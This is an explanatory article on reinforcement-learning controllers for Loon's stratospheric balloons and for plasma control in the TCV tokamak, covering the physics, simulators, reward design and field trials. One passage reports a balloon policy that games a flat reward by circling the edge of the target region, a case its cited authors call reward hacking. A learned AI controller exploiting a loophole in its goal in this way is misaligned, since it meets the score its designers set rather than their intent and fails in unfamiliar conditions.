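# Deep reinforcement learning in two field trials: Loon's stratospheric balloons and plasma control in the TCV tokamak

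## How a balloon and a tokamak are steered, and what a safety case is

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error, usually in simulation, until its actions score well against a stated goal. Between 2019 and 2022, two groups used networks trained this way to run real equipment. Loon, a company that grew out of Alphabet's research laboratory X, used them to steer stratospheric balloons that served as mobile-phone masts. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne used them to control the magnets of TCV (Tokamak à Configuration Variable), a research machine that holds hot plasma for experiments in nuclear fusion. Neither group had a mathematical proof that its network would stay within safe limits, so the justification for letting it control the equipment depends a good deal on how each machine behaves when its controller makes a mistake.

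### Steering a balloon by changing its height

Loon's production balloons of those years had no engine to push them sideways. They could only move up and down, and the wind carried them along. Alexander, Alvidrez and colleagues (2021) explain how they changed altitude in *Loon Library*, the technical report that Loon published after it closed. The balloon's outer skin does not stretch, so its volume stays almost constant. Helium fills an inner bag, and ordinary air fills the space between the bag and the skin. A compressor at the bottom forces in more air from outside, which makes the balloon denser, so it sinks until the surrounding air is as dense as it is. A valve lets some of this air out to bring the balloon up again. The later models flew at altitudes of roughly 16 to 20 kilometres.

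Winds within that band often blow in different directions at different heights. A balloon drifting east can descend into a westward wind and come back, and by repeating this it can stay near one point on the ground. Engineers call this station-keeping, and Loon measured it by the share of time a balloon spent within 50 kilometres of its target. In *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, an independent commentary on Loon's trial, Osprey explains that the controller picks a wind that blows within a small angle of the direction to the target when the balloon is out of range, and prefers light winds when it is close.

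A balloon needs about 2 to 4 hours to cross its full range of heights. Rising uses no energy, but sinking means running the compressor, which at night draws on the same batteries as the telephone equipment. Few instruments measure winds in the stratosphere, and Loon's engineers found the forecasts too inaccurate for planning a path that treats them as certain. A balloon therefore has to visit a height now and then to find out how the wind is blowing there.

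StationSeeker, the hand-designed controller that Loon used before reinforcement learning, handled uncertainty about the wind with a scoring formula. It scored each altitude by how useful the wind there would be, but moved the score towards a fixed constant when recent measurements left the wind uncertain. The balloon went to the altitude with the highest score, so it chose a known wind only if that wind scored above the constant. Otherwise, it explored altitudes where the wind was less certain.

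No controller can do much when the wind blows the same way at every height. Alexander and colleagues report that aligned winds lasting more than a day or two could carry balloons away, and that returning might take one to several weeks. Storms far below can also damage a balloon, and some countries close their airspace to it, so a poor choice of altitude can do more than delay the balloon, though the harm usually builds up over hours.

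### Holding a plasma with magnetic coils

A plasma is a gas so hot that electrons break away from their atoms, which makes it conduct electricity and respond to magnetic fields. A tokamak holds plasma in a doughnut-shaped vacuum vessel surrounded by coils. Some coils act as a transformer, driving a large current through the plasma. Others produce fields that push and pull on that current, controlling the plasma's position and shape. According to DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022), the control system has to adjust the coil voltages thousands of times a second to keep the plasma, which is hotter than the Sun's core, from touching the walls. Contact would cool the plasma and might damage the vessel. TCV has 19 control coils and a vessel 1.5 metres high and about half a metre wide. An experiment lasts three seconds at most.

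Early tokamaks held plasmas with a round cross-section. Modern ones stretch the plasma vertically because an elongated plasma keeps its energy longer, but the stretching also makes it unstable. In *An optimal real-time controller for vertical plasma stabilization*, Cruz, Moret and colleagues (2014) attribute this instability to the pull of the coils above and below the plasma. If the plasma slips down a little, the lower coils pull it further down, and they pull harder the further it goes. While the slip is small, it grows exponentially as $z(t) = z_0 e^{\gamma t}$, where $z_0$ is the initial displacement and $\gamma$ the growth rate. At an illustrative growth rate of 1,000 per second, a slip of one millimetre becomes 2.7 millimetres after one millisecond and about 15 centimetres, a tenth of the height of TCV's vessel, after five milliseconds. According to *Implications of Vertical Stability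 Control on the SPARC Tokamak* (2024), this growing displacement can end the experiment violently, and many tokamaks rely on fast feedback to prevent it.

This is one route to a disruption, a sudden loss of confinement that subjects the machine to heat and electromagnetic force. *Aligning Thermal and Current Quenches with a High Density Low-Z Injection* (2025) divides a major disruption into two phases. In the thermal quench, the plasma loses its heat, within about a millisecond in a machine like ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France. In the current quench, the electric current dies away, ideally over 50 to 150 milliseconds in ITER, mainly to limit the forces on the vessel and its lining. ITER's *Disruption mitigation* page warns of severe melting inside the vessel and mechanical strain that could shorten the life of the whole machine.

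Disruptions also happen under conventional controllers. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) cites a catalogue from JET, a large European tokamak in Britain, that recorded disruptions in roughly 3 to 4% of routine experiments. Any fair standard for a learned controller has to start from a rate like this and take account of the machine, since a disruption at the scale of ITER or a power plant can do permanent damage.

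### The conventional control stack

Engineers normally control a tokamak with several layered controllers. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022), which reports the TCV trial, describes this arrangement before presenting its own.

Before the experiment, engineers choose the plasma shapes they want, and a program, FBT at TCV, calculates the coil currents that would produce them. *Kinetic Equilibrium Prediction at TCV using RAPTOR and FBT* (2026) describes how these currents are then corrected to cancel stray fields from the transformer coils and from the eddy currents that changing fields induce. The result is a timetable of coil currents, which engineers call feedforward because it doesn't respond to what the plasma does during the experiment.

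Feedback loops correct the remaining errors during the experiment. Most are PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controllers, each of which compares one measured quantity with its target and computes a correction from the present error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. One loop stabilises the plasma's vertical position, while others control its radial position and total current. Engineers have to design the loops so that they do not disturb one another. At TCV, a coil inside the vessel handles vertical stability, and combinations of coils outside the vessel handle the slower movements.

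An outer loop controls the plasma's shape. No sensor measures the plasma's edge directly, so a program infers it from magnetic readings during the experiment, a calculation called equilibrium reconstruction. The shape controller then adjusts the coil currents. TCV's PID version, which *Experimental validation of a fast control-oriented, physics-informed surrogate model for plasma equilibrium* (2026) uses as a test case, tracks a set of gap distances along the plasma's boundary.

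The control loops run at different speeds, which simplifies the design. Cruz and colleagues explain that once a fast loop holds the plasma vertically, engineers can design the current and shape controllers as though the plasma were stable. The TCV set-up in *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) keeps this division. Vertical position stays in a loop that runs 10,000 times a second, because the instability leaves too little time for a slower one. Radial position has moved to a loop that runs 1,000 times a second and has access to equilibrium reconstruction, because the quicker estimate of radial position could differ from the reconstruction by several centimetres.

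Engineers usually design these controllers from simplified linear models of the plasma. They can use the models to calculate stability and robustness, but the results hold only while the plasma stays fairly close to the state the models describe. The work is laborious because tuning a vertical controller by experiment takes many discharges, and a new plasma shape requires substantial redesign. Degrave and colleagues used a conventional controller to form the plasma, then replaced all of these controllers with a single network that reads the sensors and sets the voltages of all 19 coils. They left the analysis of that network's robustness to future work.

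### Learning a controller by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a computer searches for a good policy instead of a person writing the control rule by hand. A policy is a function that turns observations into control commands. In both trials it was a neural network, in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers. The search adjusts those numbers to raise the reward, a score computed at each step from how well the controller is meeting its goals.

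In a toy example, a balloon floats 25 kilometres east of its target, in a wind that carries it east at 10 kilometres an hour. Lower down, a wind blows west at the same speed. Descending to it takes two hours, during which the balloon keeps drifting east. Each hour the policy chooses to rise, sink or do nothing, the same options that Osprey describes for the real controller. The policy earns 1 point for every hour that ends within 50 kilometres of the target, less 0.2 for every hour of pumping. Each ten-hour run is an episode.

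If the balloon stays at its current altitude, it is 35 kilometres away after one hour, 45 after two and 55 after three, so it earns 2 points and then nothing. If it sinks at once, it also drifts out to 45 kilometres, but the lower wind then carries it back across the target, and it is still within range when the episode ends. It earns 10 points, minus 0.4 for pumping, for a total of 9.6. In the first hour, though, sinking earns 0.8 points and staying earns 1, so a controller that chose actions only by their next reward would never descend.

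For this reason many training algorithms also learn a value estimate, a prediction of the total reward that will follow a given action in a given situation. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ (unrelated to the growth rate above), the value is $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, where $r_n$ is the reward for hour $n$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, staying put has a value of 1.9 and sinking about 6.1. The algorithm starts without these figures, so it tries actions partly at random, records what follows, corrects its estimates and shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. In the method used at TCV, a second network, the critic, supplies the estimates during training, and only the policy runs on the machine.

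This procedure does not forbid any action outright. Designers can attach a large penalty to crossing a limit, and training will then make crossings rare in the situations that arise during training. How the network will respond to a situation unlike any of those is unknown.

### From the simulator to the machine

Learning by trial and error is slow on real equipment, and the errors are sometimes expensive. Each TCV experiment lasts up to three seconds, after which the machine needs 15 minutes to cool down and reset, and several research groups share it. DeepMind therefore trained its controllers in a simulator, although simulating one second of plasma still took many hours of computer time.

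A policy trained this way fits the simulator, including its mistakes. Suppose the toy balloon's simulator wrongly allows it to descend in one hour, when the real balloon needs two. In the simulator, a policy can wait an hour before descending and never leave the 50-kilometre circle. On the real balloon, the same policy drifts out to 55 kilometres. Engineers call this mismatch the sim-to-real gap. TCV's condition changes from day to day, and its simulator represents some plasma behaviour poorly. For the balloons, the main gap was in the winds, much of which had to be guessed because data were sparse.

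The usual remedy is parameter variation, or domain randomisation, in which designers change uncertain physical quantities between simulated runs so that the policy must cope with a range of values. If the toy balloon's descent took one hour in some episodes and two in others, waiting would no longer be worthwhile. The remedy covers only the quantities the designers think to vary, and only over the ranges they choose. Degrave and colleagues then ran their policies on TCV without any further training, which researchers call zero-shot transfer. The first test on the real plasma was therefore also the first check on whether the simulator had been good enough.

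### Safety cases, protective layers and proofs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. It starts from a main claim, for example that a test flight will not endanger other aircraft, and breaks it into smaller claims that test results, calculations or operating records can support. It also states its assumptions. The argument applies only to the given use, so a case for flights over open ocean would need more work before it covered flights over a city. No published safety case is known for either trial, so any account of how the two teams justified their trials is a reconstruction from their technical writing.

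Much of the evidence in a safety case may concern equipment and software around the network. A safety layer is software outside the policy that blocks or replaces commands that would break a limit. On a balloon, it might block a descent that would drain the batteries before sunrise. A fallback controller is simpler than the main one and takes over when the main one fails or leaves its permitted range. On a tokamak, the conventional stack could be the fallback. An interlock works independently of any controller and shuts equipment down when a limit is reached, for instance by cutting power to a coil that carries too much current. Degrave and colleagues state that their controllers "are not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions", and they recommend a fallback controller or an interlock on any tokamak that cannot tolerate certain kinds of disruption.

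Shutting down has different consequences on the two machines. A balloon that stops steering stays aloft and drifts, so people usually have hours to respond. An elongated plasma can hit the wall within milliseconds of losing vertical control. An interlock on a tokamak may therefore protect the coils and power supplies but lose the plasma.

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a controlled system stays within stated limits under stated assumptions. If a balloon must never sink below 16 kilometres, 300 flights without a breach are useful evidence that it meets this requirement. But if the true chance of a breach were 1% per flight, the chance of seeing none in 300 flights would still be about one in twenty. The record also covers only the weather and faults that occurred during those flights.

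A proof can instead show that the balloon never sinks below 16 kilometres. It assumes that the balloon never sinks more than 50 metres in any minute; one that crosses 4 kilometres in two hours sinks about 33 metres a minute. A safety layer checks the altitude once a minute and, if the reading is below 16.05 kilometres, keeps the compressor off for the next minute. The proof also assumes that the balloon does not sink during that minute. A balloon that starts a minute at 16.05 kilometres or higher therefore cannot end it below 16, and one that starts between 16 and 16.05 does not sink at all. The same reasoning covers every later minute, so the balloon stays at 16 kilometres or higher even if the neural network issues the worst possible command every time.

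The proof's weak point is its assumptions. Alexander and colleagues report that tall clouds can cool the lifting gas, so a balloon above them loses buoyancy even with its compressor off. A proof that assumes otherwise would still be valid, but the balloon could sink below its minimum altitude. Test flights near storms might well have exposed the false assumption, though they could never cover every command that a network might issue.

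## How Loon's controller was trained in simulation

Loon already had a working steering controller, StationSeeker, when it turned to reinforcement learning. Loon's technical report describes three layers of navigation software. Fleet-level programs assigned balloons to regions and set their arrival times. A long-range program planned weeks ahead and mapped the best direction of travel from every point on the globe. In the lowest layer, StationSeeker chose one balloon's altitude to meet a nearby objective, such as staying close to a target. Loon first trained its networks as drop-in replacements for StationSeeker. The software ran in data centres and sent commands to the balloons by radio, so the network did not have to run on the balloon.

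### StationSeeker's scoring rule

Loon called StationSeeker's score for an altitude $x$ its promise. The score combined two numbers. Goodness, $G$, measured how useful the wind at that altitude was expected to be. Confidence, $C$, ran from 0 for an unknown wind to 1 for one that a balloon had just measured. The following formula is a reconstruction from the report's description of each term:

$$V(x) = (1 - C(x))\,k + (C(x) + \varepsilon)\,G(x)$$

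The first term rewards exploration, and the second rewards using a wind already known to be good. Here $k$ is the constant that a known wind has to beat, and $\varepsilon$ is a very small number.

If $k$ is 0.6 and $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, a recently measured wind with a confidence of 0.9 and a goodness of 0.7 scores 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.69. An unexplored altitude with the same forecast goodness but a confidence of 0.1 scores 0.61, so the balloon stays in the known wind. If both winds have a goodness of 0.5, the known one scores 0.51 and the unexplored one 0.59, so the balloon moves to the unexplored altitude. Where confidence is zero everywhere, the score reduces to $k + \varepsilon G$, and the small $\varepsilon G$ term only determines which unknown altitude the balloon tries first.

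The software scored winds differently depending on the balloon's distance from its target. Far from the target, the score depended on the angle between the wind and the direction to the target. Near the target, a slow wind scored well whatever its direction, because a balloon that barely moves stays in range. At distances in between, the software blended the two measures. It divided the altitude range into slices spanning 50 pascals of air pressure, roughly 30 to 60 metres at these heights, and recalculated the scores whenever new wind data arrived.

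Years of flying led Loon's engineers to make several corrections. They added a penalty for large changes of altitude. They also found that balloons often made long trips to learn about a very small part of the range, so they replaced the confidence at each altitude with the average confidence between it and the balloon. In the example above, suppose three well-known slices, each with a confidence of 0.9, lie on the way to the unexplored one. The average is then 0.7, and the unexplored altitude scores 0.53 instead of 0.59. Its lead over the known wind shrinks from 0.08 to 0.02, which the penalty for moving could easily cancel. A later version projected the balloon's path a few hours along each wind and scored its average distance from the target region, counting positions inside the region as zero.

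Even with these refinements, the rule chose whatever scored best at that moment, without working out where the balloon would be after the next few moves. Loon also had controllers that planned ahead by simulating sequences of moves and choosing the best one. One of them, the Very Simple Planner, looked eight to ten hours ahead. In *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Salvatore Candido, Loon's chief technology officer, explains that a planner could not check every sequence because three choices at each of 960 decisions give about $3^{960}$ sequences, a number with 459 digits. Pruning makes the search manageable, but Loon found that its planners, which treated the forecasts as certain, chose routes that a small change in the wind could spoil.

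Reinforcement learning offered a way to look ahead without searching during the flight. Loon also had a practical reason to use it, because it expected more types of balloon, more locations and more kinds of service, each of which would need its own carefully tuned controller. With a training system in place, engineers could produce a new controller by changing the simulation or the goal and retraining.

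### The simulator and its winds

Loon built its simulator largely from the software that already ran the fleet. It connected most of the production code for navigation, health monitoring, and avoiding storms and closed airspace to a simplified model of the balloon's hardware and electronics. The engineers therefore didn't have to write a second, approximate version of the navigation system, and faults in how the programs worked together might appear before a flight. A fault in a pump or valve would appear only if the hardware model included it.

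The winds were harder to reproduce. Loon used ERA5, a reconstruction of historical weather (a "reanalysis") that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining old observations with a weather model. Loon's data covered 1979 to 2018 in hourly steps. But ground instruments, weather balloons and airliners take few measurements at the heights where Loon flew, and nearly all the relevant direct measurements came from Loon's own balloons. Loon found that the reanalysis did not consistently match the real structure or strength of the winds at those heights.

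Those measurements let Loon check the forecasts. The average error of the ECMWF forecast, measured as the length of the difference between the predicted and actual wind vectors, was about 4.5 metres per second for the present moment, rising roughly linearly to 7 metres per second for a forecast ten days ahead. A steady error of 4.5 metres per second in one direction would displace a balloon by 50 kilometres, the radius of the target circle, in a little over three hours.

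In flight, a program called WindGP corrected the wind forecast with measurements from the balloon and others nearby. It used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates values between measured points and gives the uncertainty of each estimate. The estimates relied mostly on measurements near the place, height and time at which a balloon had taken them, and increasingly on the forecast further away. Loon reports that this reduced the error in the immediate forecast by more than 75%, which would bring it from 4.5 metres per second to about 1. StationSeeker's confidence figure came from the uncertainties in these estimates.

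A simulator has to reproduce forecast errors as well as the wind. If it gave the controller the same wind data that it used to move the balloon, every forecast would be perfect, and any controller would look far better than it was. Exploration would have no value, and training would produce a policy that relied completely on forecasts. Loon therefore gave the controller the reanalysis, $W_0$, as its forecast and moved the balloon with the wind $W = W_0 + b$, where $b$ is random noise.

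The noise also added small-scale variation to the winds. Reanalyses and forecasts tend to show wind strengthening smoothly across a country the size of Kenya, whereas the real wind rises, drops and rises again. Loon found that these small-scale changes greatly affected how well its steering worked. Flight operations used the same noise in a program named Oracle, which simulated each balloon's future path many times, perturbing the forecast differently each time, and outlined the area the balloon might reach.

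This is a form of parameter variation in which the wind is the uncertain quantity. It prepares the policy for forecast errors of the size and pattern that the engineers put into $b$. Loon could compare that pattern with its own flight records, but only for the regions and seasons where it had flown. Errors can also be much larger than average. According to the documentation for the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory's *RLHAB*, an open simulator for training balloon controllers, the forecast direction is occasionally wrong by up to 180 degrees, and forecasts typically give only 5 to 10 values over a 10-kilometre range of heights.

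Loon's simulator was proprietary, but Google researchers and members of the former Loon team built a related, open simulator, which Greaves and Castro (2022) announced in *The Balloon Learning Environment*. It doesn't need the large archive of historical winds, because a neural network trained on that archive generates new forecasts with similar characteristics. A noise model then turns each forecast into the wind that the balloon meets. Most of what outsiders have since learned about Loon's controller comes from experiments in this simulator.

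Its balloon physics is simple enough to state. The balloon moves sideways exactly as fast as the wind. Its vertical speed $\dot h$ follows from a balance of forces, which Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, write as

$$\rho V g - m g = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\, C_d A\, |\dot h|\,\dot h$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of the air, $V$ the balloon's volume, $m$ its total mass, $g$ the acceleration of gravity, $A$ its cross-section and $C_d$ its drag coefficient. The left side is lift minus weight, and the right side is air resistance. The compressor shifts this balance by raising $m$. The simulator ignores the brief acceleration at the start of each move, which matters little when a full descent takes hours. Every ten seconds, it also updates the gas temperature, the pressure in the skin and the charge in the battery.

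### Inputs, actions and reward

Loon called the project Sleepwalk and named its successive controllers after kinds of pasta. The best documented is Perciatelli44, which Loon later flew over the Pacific. The open simulator includes this controller.

The network receives a list of numbers describing the balloon and the air above and below it. Pasetsky and colleagues describe the wind inputs as the corrected forecast from the Gaussian process at fixed pressure levels. According to Greaves and Castro, the simulator supplies the true wind only at the balloon's own altitude, and estimates with their uncertainty at other altitudes. The remaining inputs describe the balloon's state, including its position and battery charge. The inputs don't include the winds 200 kilometres away, so the network can anticipate them only through regularities it learned in training.

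The network chooses whether the balloon should rise, sink or do neither. In the open simulator it makes this choice every three minutes, or 960 times in a two-day flight. Unlike StationSeeker, which chose a destination altitude, the network chooses only the next action and may choose a different one three minutes later.

Perciatelli44's reward is mostly a matter of distance. Saunders, Saeedi and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Optimal Launch Sites of High-Altitude Latex-Balloons using Bayesian Optimisation*, reproduce the distance part from Loon's published work. A step that ends less than 50 kilometres from the target earns 1. Any other step earns

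$$0.4 \times 2^{-(d-\rho)/\tau}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the target, $\rho$ is best read here as the 50-kilometre radius, and $\tau$ is the distance over which the reward halves. With an illustrative $\tau$ of 100 kilometres, a balloon just outside the circle earns 0.4 per step, and one 150 kilometres from the target earns 0.2.

The sudden drop in reward from 1 to 0.4 at the edge of the circle strongly favours staying inside, because a step there gets two and a half times the reward of a step just outside. The gradual decline farther out encourages the policy to return. If every position outside gave zero reward, a balloon 300 kilometres away would get the same reward whether it drifted closer or farther away, and the algorithm would learn nothing from it until some run happened to reach the circle.

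The reward has no term for exploration, which StationSeeker's designers had to write into their formula. Visiting an altitude where the wind is unknown increases the total reward only if it later leads to more time near the target. The policy has to learn through training when that is likely.

Pasetsky and colleagues report that the reward includes a further term to encourage safe use of power. The simulated battery also limits what the balloon can do, since a balloon that pumps heavily in the evening may be unable to descend before dawn. Greaves and Castro report that trained controllers learned on their own to descend in the afternoon, while the solar panels can drive the pump. The balloon then starts the night low and can reach any higher wind without drawing on the battery, because rising uses almost no energy.

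Candido reports that Loon put a separate safety layer around the network, and the versions in regular service also had to avoid storms and closed airspace.

### Learning a distribution of outcomes

The training algorithm was a form of Q-learning. It learns a value estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$, assuming that the controller takes the best available actions afterwards. The policy is then simply to take the action with the highest value. After each simulated step, the algorithm has a reward $r$ and a new situation $s'$, and it moves its old estimate a little way towards

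$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The second part is the algorithm's estimate of the most reward it can collect from the new situation onward, discounted by $\gamma$. Early in training these estimates are very poor. But the simulation supplies the actual rewards, and information about them spreads backwards from each situation to the one before it as the corrections accumulate.

The discount factor matters a lot when steps are this short. A two-hour descent takes 40 steps. With the toy balloon's discount factor of 0.9, a reward 40 steps away would count for about 1.5% of its full value, so the policy would hardly ever descend. With a factor of 0.99, the same reward would count for 67%. Steering a balloon therefore requires a factor very close to 1, which means the algorithm has to estimate total rewards that depend on many hours of uncertain wind.

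Ordinary Q-learning keeps only the average of those totals. Loon used a distributional version, which estimates the range of possible outcomes for each action. Candido credits this version to Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos. For example, staying in a known wind might reliably lead to a total of 6, while descending into an unknown one might lead to 10 half the time and 2 the other half. Both actions average 6, but a distributional network represents them differently.

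It does so by quantile regression. The 90% quantile is the value that an outcome stays below nine times in ten. To learn it, the algorithm starts with a guess, raises it by 0.9 of a small step whenever a new outcome is higher, and lowers it by 0.1 of that step whenever one is lower. The corrections cancel out, and the guess stops drifting, when one outcome in ten is higher. Other weights give other quantiles, so a network can learn several for each action to approximate the whole distribution. The algorithm adds the latest reward to the discounted quantiles of the next situation and uses the results as sample outcomes, so it doesn't have to wait for the end of a flight.

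The method suits a balloon because most of the wind is unmeasured, so the same inputs may lead to a night near the target or a long drift away from it. Learning both possibilities gives the network more information than learning an average that may never occur.

In its standard form, quantile-regression Q-learning does not make the controller cautious, because it averages each action's quantiles and takes the action with the highest average. It would rate the two actions above as equal, even though one of them can go badly. A designer who wanted caution could have the policy rank actions by a low quantile instead, but this would somewhat reduce average performance.

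Training took weeks. It used tens of millions of simulated flight hours according to Candido, but millions according to Loon's later report. Ten million hours is more than 1,100 years of flying, and about ten times what Loon's fleet had flown when the first learned controller took off in 2019. After training, each decision needed only one pass through the network, which Pasetsky and colleagues timed at about a millisecond in the open simulator.

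### What simulation could validate

According to Candido, the learned controllers clearly outperformed StationSeeker on Loon's own simulation benchmark. The measure is again TWR50, the share of time spent within a radius of 50 kilometres. A simulator suits such comparisons because it can give two controllers identical winds, which two real balloons never have, and can repeat the test often enough to remove most of the luck. The Balloon Learning Environment's *Getting Started* guide describes a small test of 100 simulated flights for a rough impression and a large one of 10,000, which can take 300 hours on a graphics processor.

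When Pasetsky and colleagues ran Perciatelli44 through 10,000 two-day flights, its average TWR50 was 31.8%, with a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points. With 100 flights, the margin would be about 6 points, wide enough to hide a real improvement. The average is a poor guide to any particular deployment, because the test uses random places near the equator and random dates over four years, including times when no controller could have kept the balloon in position.

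The network beat StationSeeker, a hand-written rule, but that result doesn't show how it compares with a planner. Pasetsky and colleagues argue that researchers had not properly compared learned balloon controllers with planners, so they built a planner for the comparison. Their program simulates a 12-hour plan and calculates how a small change in each control input would alter the result. It then adjusts the plan to reduce the balloon's distance from the target and avoid draining the battery. The balloon follows the plan for 72 minutes before the program makes a new one.

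The planner spent 39.4% of the time within range, against Perciatelli44's 31.8%, a gain of about 1.8 hours a day. It also averaged fewer power violations per flight, 8.7 against 22.1. A violation means that the battery fell so low that the simulator blocked further descent. The planner also scored higher on Perciatelli44's own reward, 513 against 426, although it was pursuing a slightly different goal. A badly chosen reward therefore cannot explain the network's weaker result. Pasetsky and colleagues suggest that the network may have been unable to represent a better strategy, or that training stopped before it found one, but they could not determine which from their experiments.

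A third possibility is that some of Perciatelli44's shortfall came from the change of simulator. It was trained in Loon's simulator, with Loon's winds, but compared with the planner in a different simulator with generated winds. The planner also predicted the balloon's motion using the test simulator's own equations, an advantage it would not have in the stratosphere. This advantage cannot explain the whole gap, because the planner still performed better when it used a much cruder model of the balloon.

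When Pasetsky and colleagues increased the wind noise step by step, the planner lost its lead over Perciatelli44 at about three times the normal level. The planner treats its estimate of the wind as exact, so it commits to plans that the real wind does not support, a weakness Loon had already described. Perciatelli44's performance declined less, possibly because its inputs cap the wind speed, which keeps extreme winds from pushing the network far outside the range it learned from. The ranking of the two controllers therefore depends on the size of the forecast errors, which the simulator's designers set.

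Loon's reward is the same everywhere inside the target circle. Saunders and colleagues tested how this affects what a policy learns, using simulated latex balloons, which steer by venting helium and dropping sand. They trained one policy on Loon's distance reward and another on a version that is highest at the centre and about a quarter lower at the edge. By the end of training, both policies spent about 45 steps per flight inside the circle. On winds from a month held out of training, the policy with Loon's reward spent 14.1 steps per flight there and the other spent 23.2. Only 29% of the first policy's flights reached the circle, compared with 49% of the second's.

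The flight paths suggested a reason. The policy with the flat reward had learned to travel around the circumference. In the training winds, this kept the balloon in the region longer than crossing the middle would have, but in unfamiliar winds, a small error at the edge can take the balloon out of the region. Saunders and colleagues call this behavior reward hacking, meaning that the policy raises its score by exploiting a loophole in how the designers defined the goal.

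Greaves and Castro observed much the same behaviour in Perciatelli44 and presented it as a strength. In their example, StationSeeker heads straight for the centre and the wind pushes it out on the other side, while Perciatelli44 plans ahead and stays in range longer by keeping to the edge. Both readings can be correct, because flying near the edge works well when the wind estimate is accurate but is risky when it isn't. The latex-balloon result shows that two policies can look equally good in training and differ widely afterwards, so a test on winds kept out of training is more informative than a high training score. The result does not transfer directly to Loon, whose balloons, training method and amount of training were all different, and with only one policy per reward, some of the gap may be chance.

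Test results also depend on which winds are held back from training. Saunders and colleagues trained on November to January and tested on February, around a single location, and even their better policy's time in range fell by about half. They cite earlier work, including Loon's, which found that station-keeping performance varies with the season and the time of day. A controller that does well in a season of varied winds may therefore do worse when the winds align. Loon's four decades of reanalysis covered a much broader range of weather, though all of it came from the same kind of reconstruction and had the same weakness at high altitude.

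For safety, rare failures matter more than average time in range. The documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment lists running out of power, flying too low, and letting the pressure in the skin become too high or too low. A safety layer partly protects against each of these, but critical failures remain possible in extreme conditions. Engineers can simulate many more flights than they can test for real. If 10,000 simulated flights passed without a given kind of failure, its chance would very probably be below 0.03% per flight, by the same arithmetic as for 300 real flights. That limit would hardly apply to a leaking skin or a failing pump unless the engineers had modelled those faults, and it would not apply at all to a kind of wind that the noise model never produces.

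Loon's engineers knew that good simulation results might not carry over to real flights. Candido writes that the first flight, above Peru in July 2019, was meant to show whether the differences between simulation and reality would prevent further progress.

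## The balloon flights over Peru and the Pacific

### Two balloons over Peru

Loon first flew a learned controller in July 2019, in the stratosphere above Peru. The network, cannelloni7, was an early one in the Sleepwalk series. A second balloon, controlled by StationSeeker, flew nearby for comparison. Candido reports that both controllers worked throughout the test without human intervention. Engineers compared the balloons' distances over time from a Romer box, a ground device that Loon used to measure mobile-phone service.

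The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the box for the whole test. Alexander and colleagues plot both balloons' distances against the 50-kilometre limit and report that the learned controller had the better TWR50 and avoided StationSeeker's long drifts away from the target. It also flew a smoother path, which Candido notes is the opposite of what one might expect from a purely learned controller. He and a colleague were convinced that the method worked when they watched it tack smoothly through a very local wind pattern.

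Even a single flight can reveal a large mismatch between simulation and reality. If the simulator had badly misjudged the winds or the balloon's rate of descent, the network might have lost its target within a day or two, but in fact it held the target better than Loon's existing controller.

The flight is much weaker evidence of how much better the network was. Two balloons in different places meet different winds, and one pump may be in better condition than the other. If the two controllers had been equally good, the learned one would still have come out ahead about half the time. Hundreds of distance readings don't solve this problem, because a balloon that has drifted away stays away for many hours, so the readings largely repeat one another. To distinguish the controllers' effect from chance, Loon would have had to repeat the test many times, swapping the controllers between balloons.

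The two balloons may also have helped each other. If they shared wind measurements during the test, as Loon's balloons usually did, the learned controller could have used winds that StationSeeker's balloon had spent time and power finding. StationSeeker would also have received the other balloon's measurements, so it is unclear which controller gained more.

### Thirty-nine days over the Pacific

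Candido compares the first test to a single game, which chance can decide, and the second to a full season. In the second test, Loon used a newer network, Perciatelli44, to keep balloons within 50 kilometres of a point on the equator in the Pacific Ocean. The network steered a group of balloons for nearly 3,000 flight hours over 39 days, an average of about three balloons at a time.

One of the balloons in the experiment was HBAL703, which set Loon's endurance record. According to Candido (2020), in *312 Days in the Stratosphere*, it took off from Puerto Rico in May 2019, provided test service in Peru for three months and later spent seven months over the Pacific. It landed in Mexico in March 2020, so it took part in the experiment between the Peru test and that date.

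Perciatelli44 kept the balloons in range more often than StationSeeker and used less power. Loon had deliberately picked a location where it knew StationSeeker performed extremely well, which left little room for improvement. For the same reason, the time in range over the Pacific is a poor guide to how either controller would perform elsewhere.

The winds were also unusually favourable. Osprey explains that above the equator, opposing winds slowly descend from about 30 kilometres and die out near 15, reversing direction about every 14 months. The varied winds needed for station-keeping therefore last only months at a time. During Loon's test, larger disturbances from high latitudes also reached the tropical stratosphere, and Osprey thinks they probably made station-keeping easier. He warns that the system might not do as well elsewhere, though a skilful controller might exploit smaller and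 faster variations in the wind.

If balloons under both controllers flew in the same weeks, the disturbances would have helped both, so they would explain a high time in range better than they would explain Perciatelli44's lead over StationSeeker. Candido describes how StationSeeker flew but does not give its flight hours, so the size of the comparison group is unclear from his account.

### How large was the improvement?

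Candido gives no percentages for either test. *How to Drive a Balloon*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in real-world tests the learned controller stayed on target 7 percent more often and cut energy use by "4 watts day". The first figure could mean seven percentage points of a day, or about 1 hour 40 minutes. It could also mean 7 percent more than StationSeeker's own time in range. If StationSeeker had been in range 70 percent of the time, for example, the gain would be about 1 hour 10 minutes a day. The second figure most plausibly means that the average power draw fell by 4 watts, since a watt is already a rate of energy use. That would save 96 watt-hours a day, which the balloon could use for its telephone equipment.

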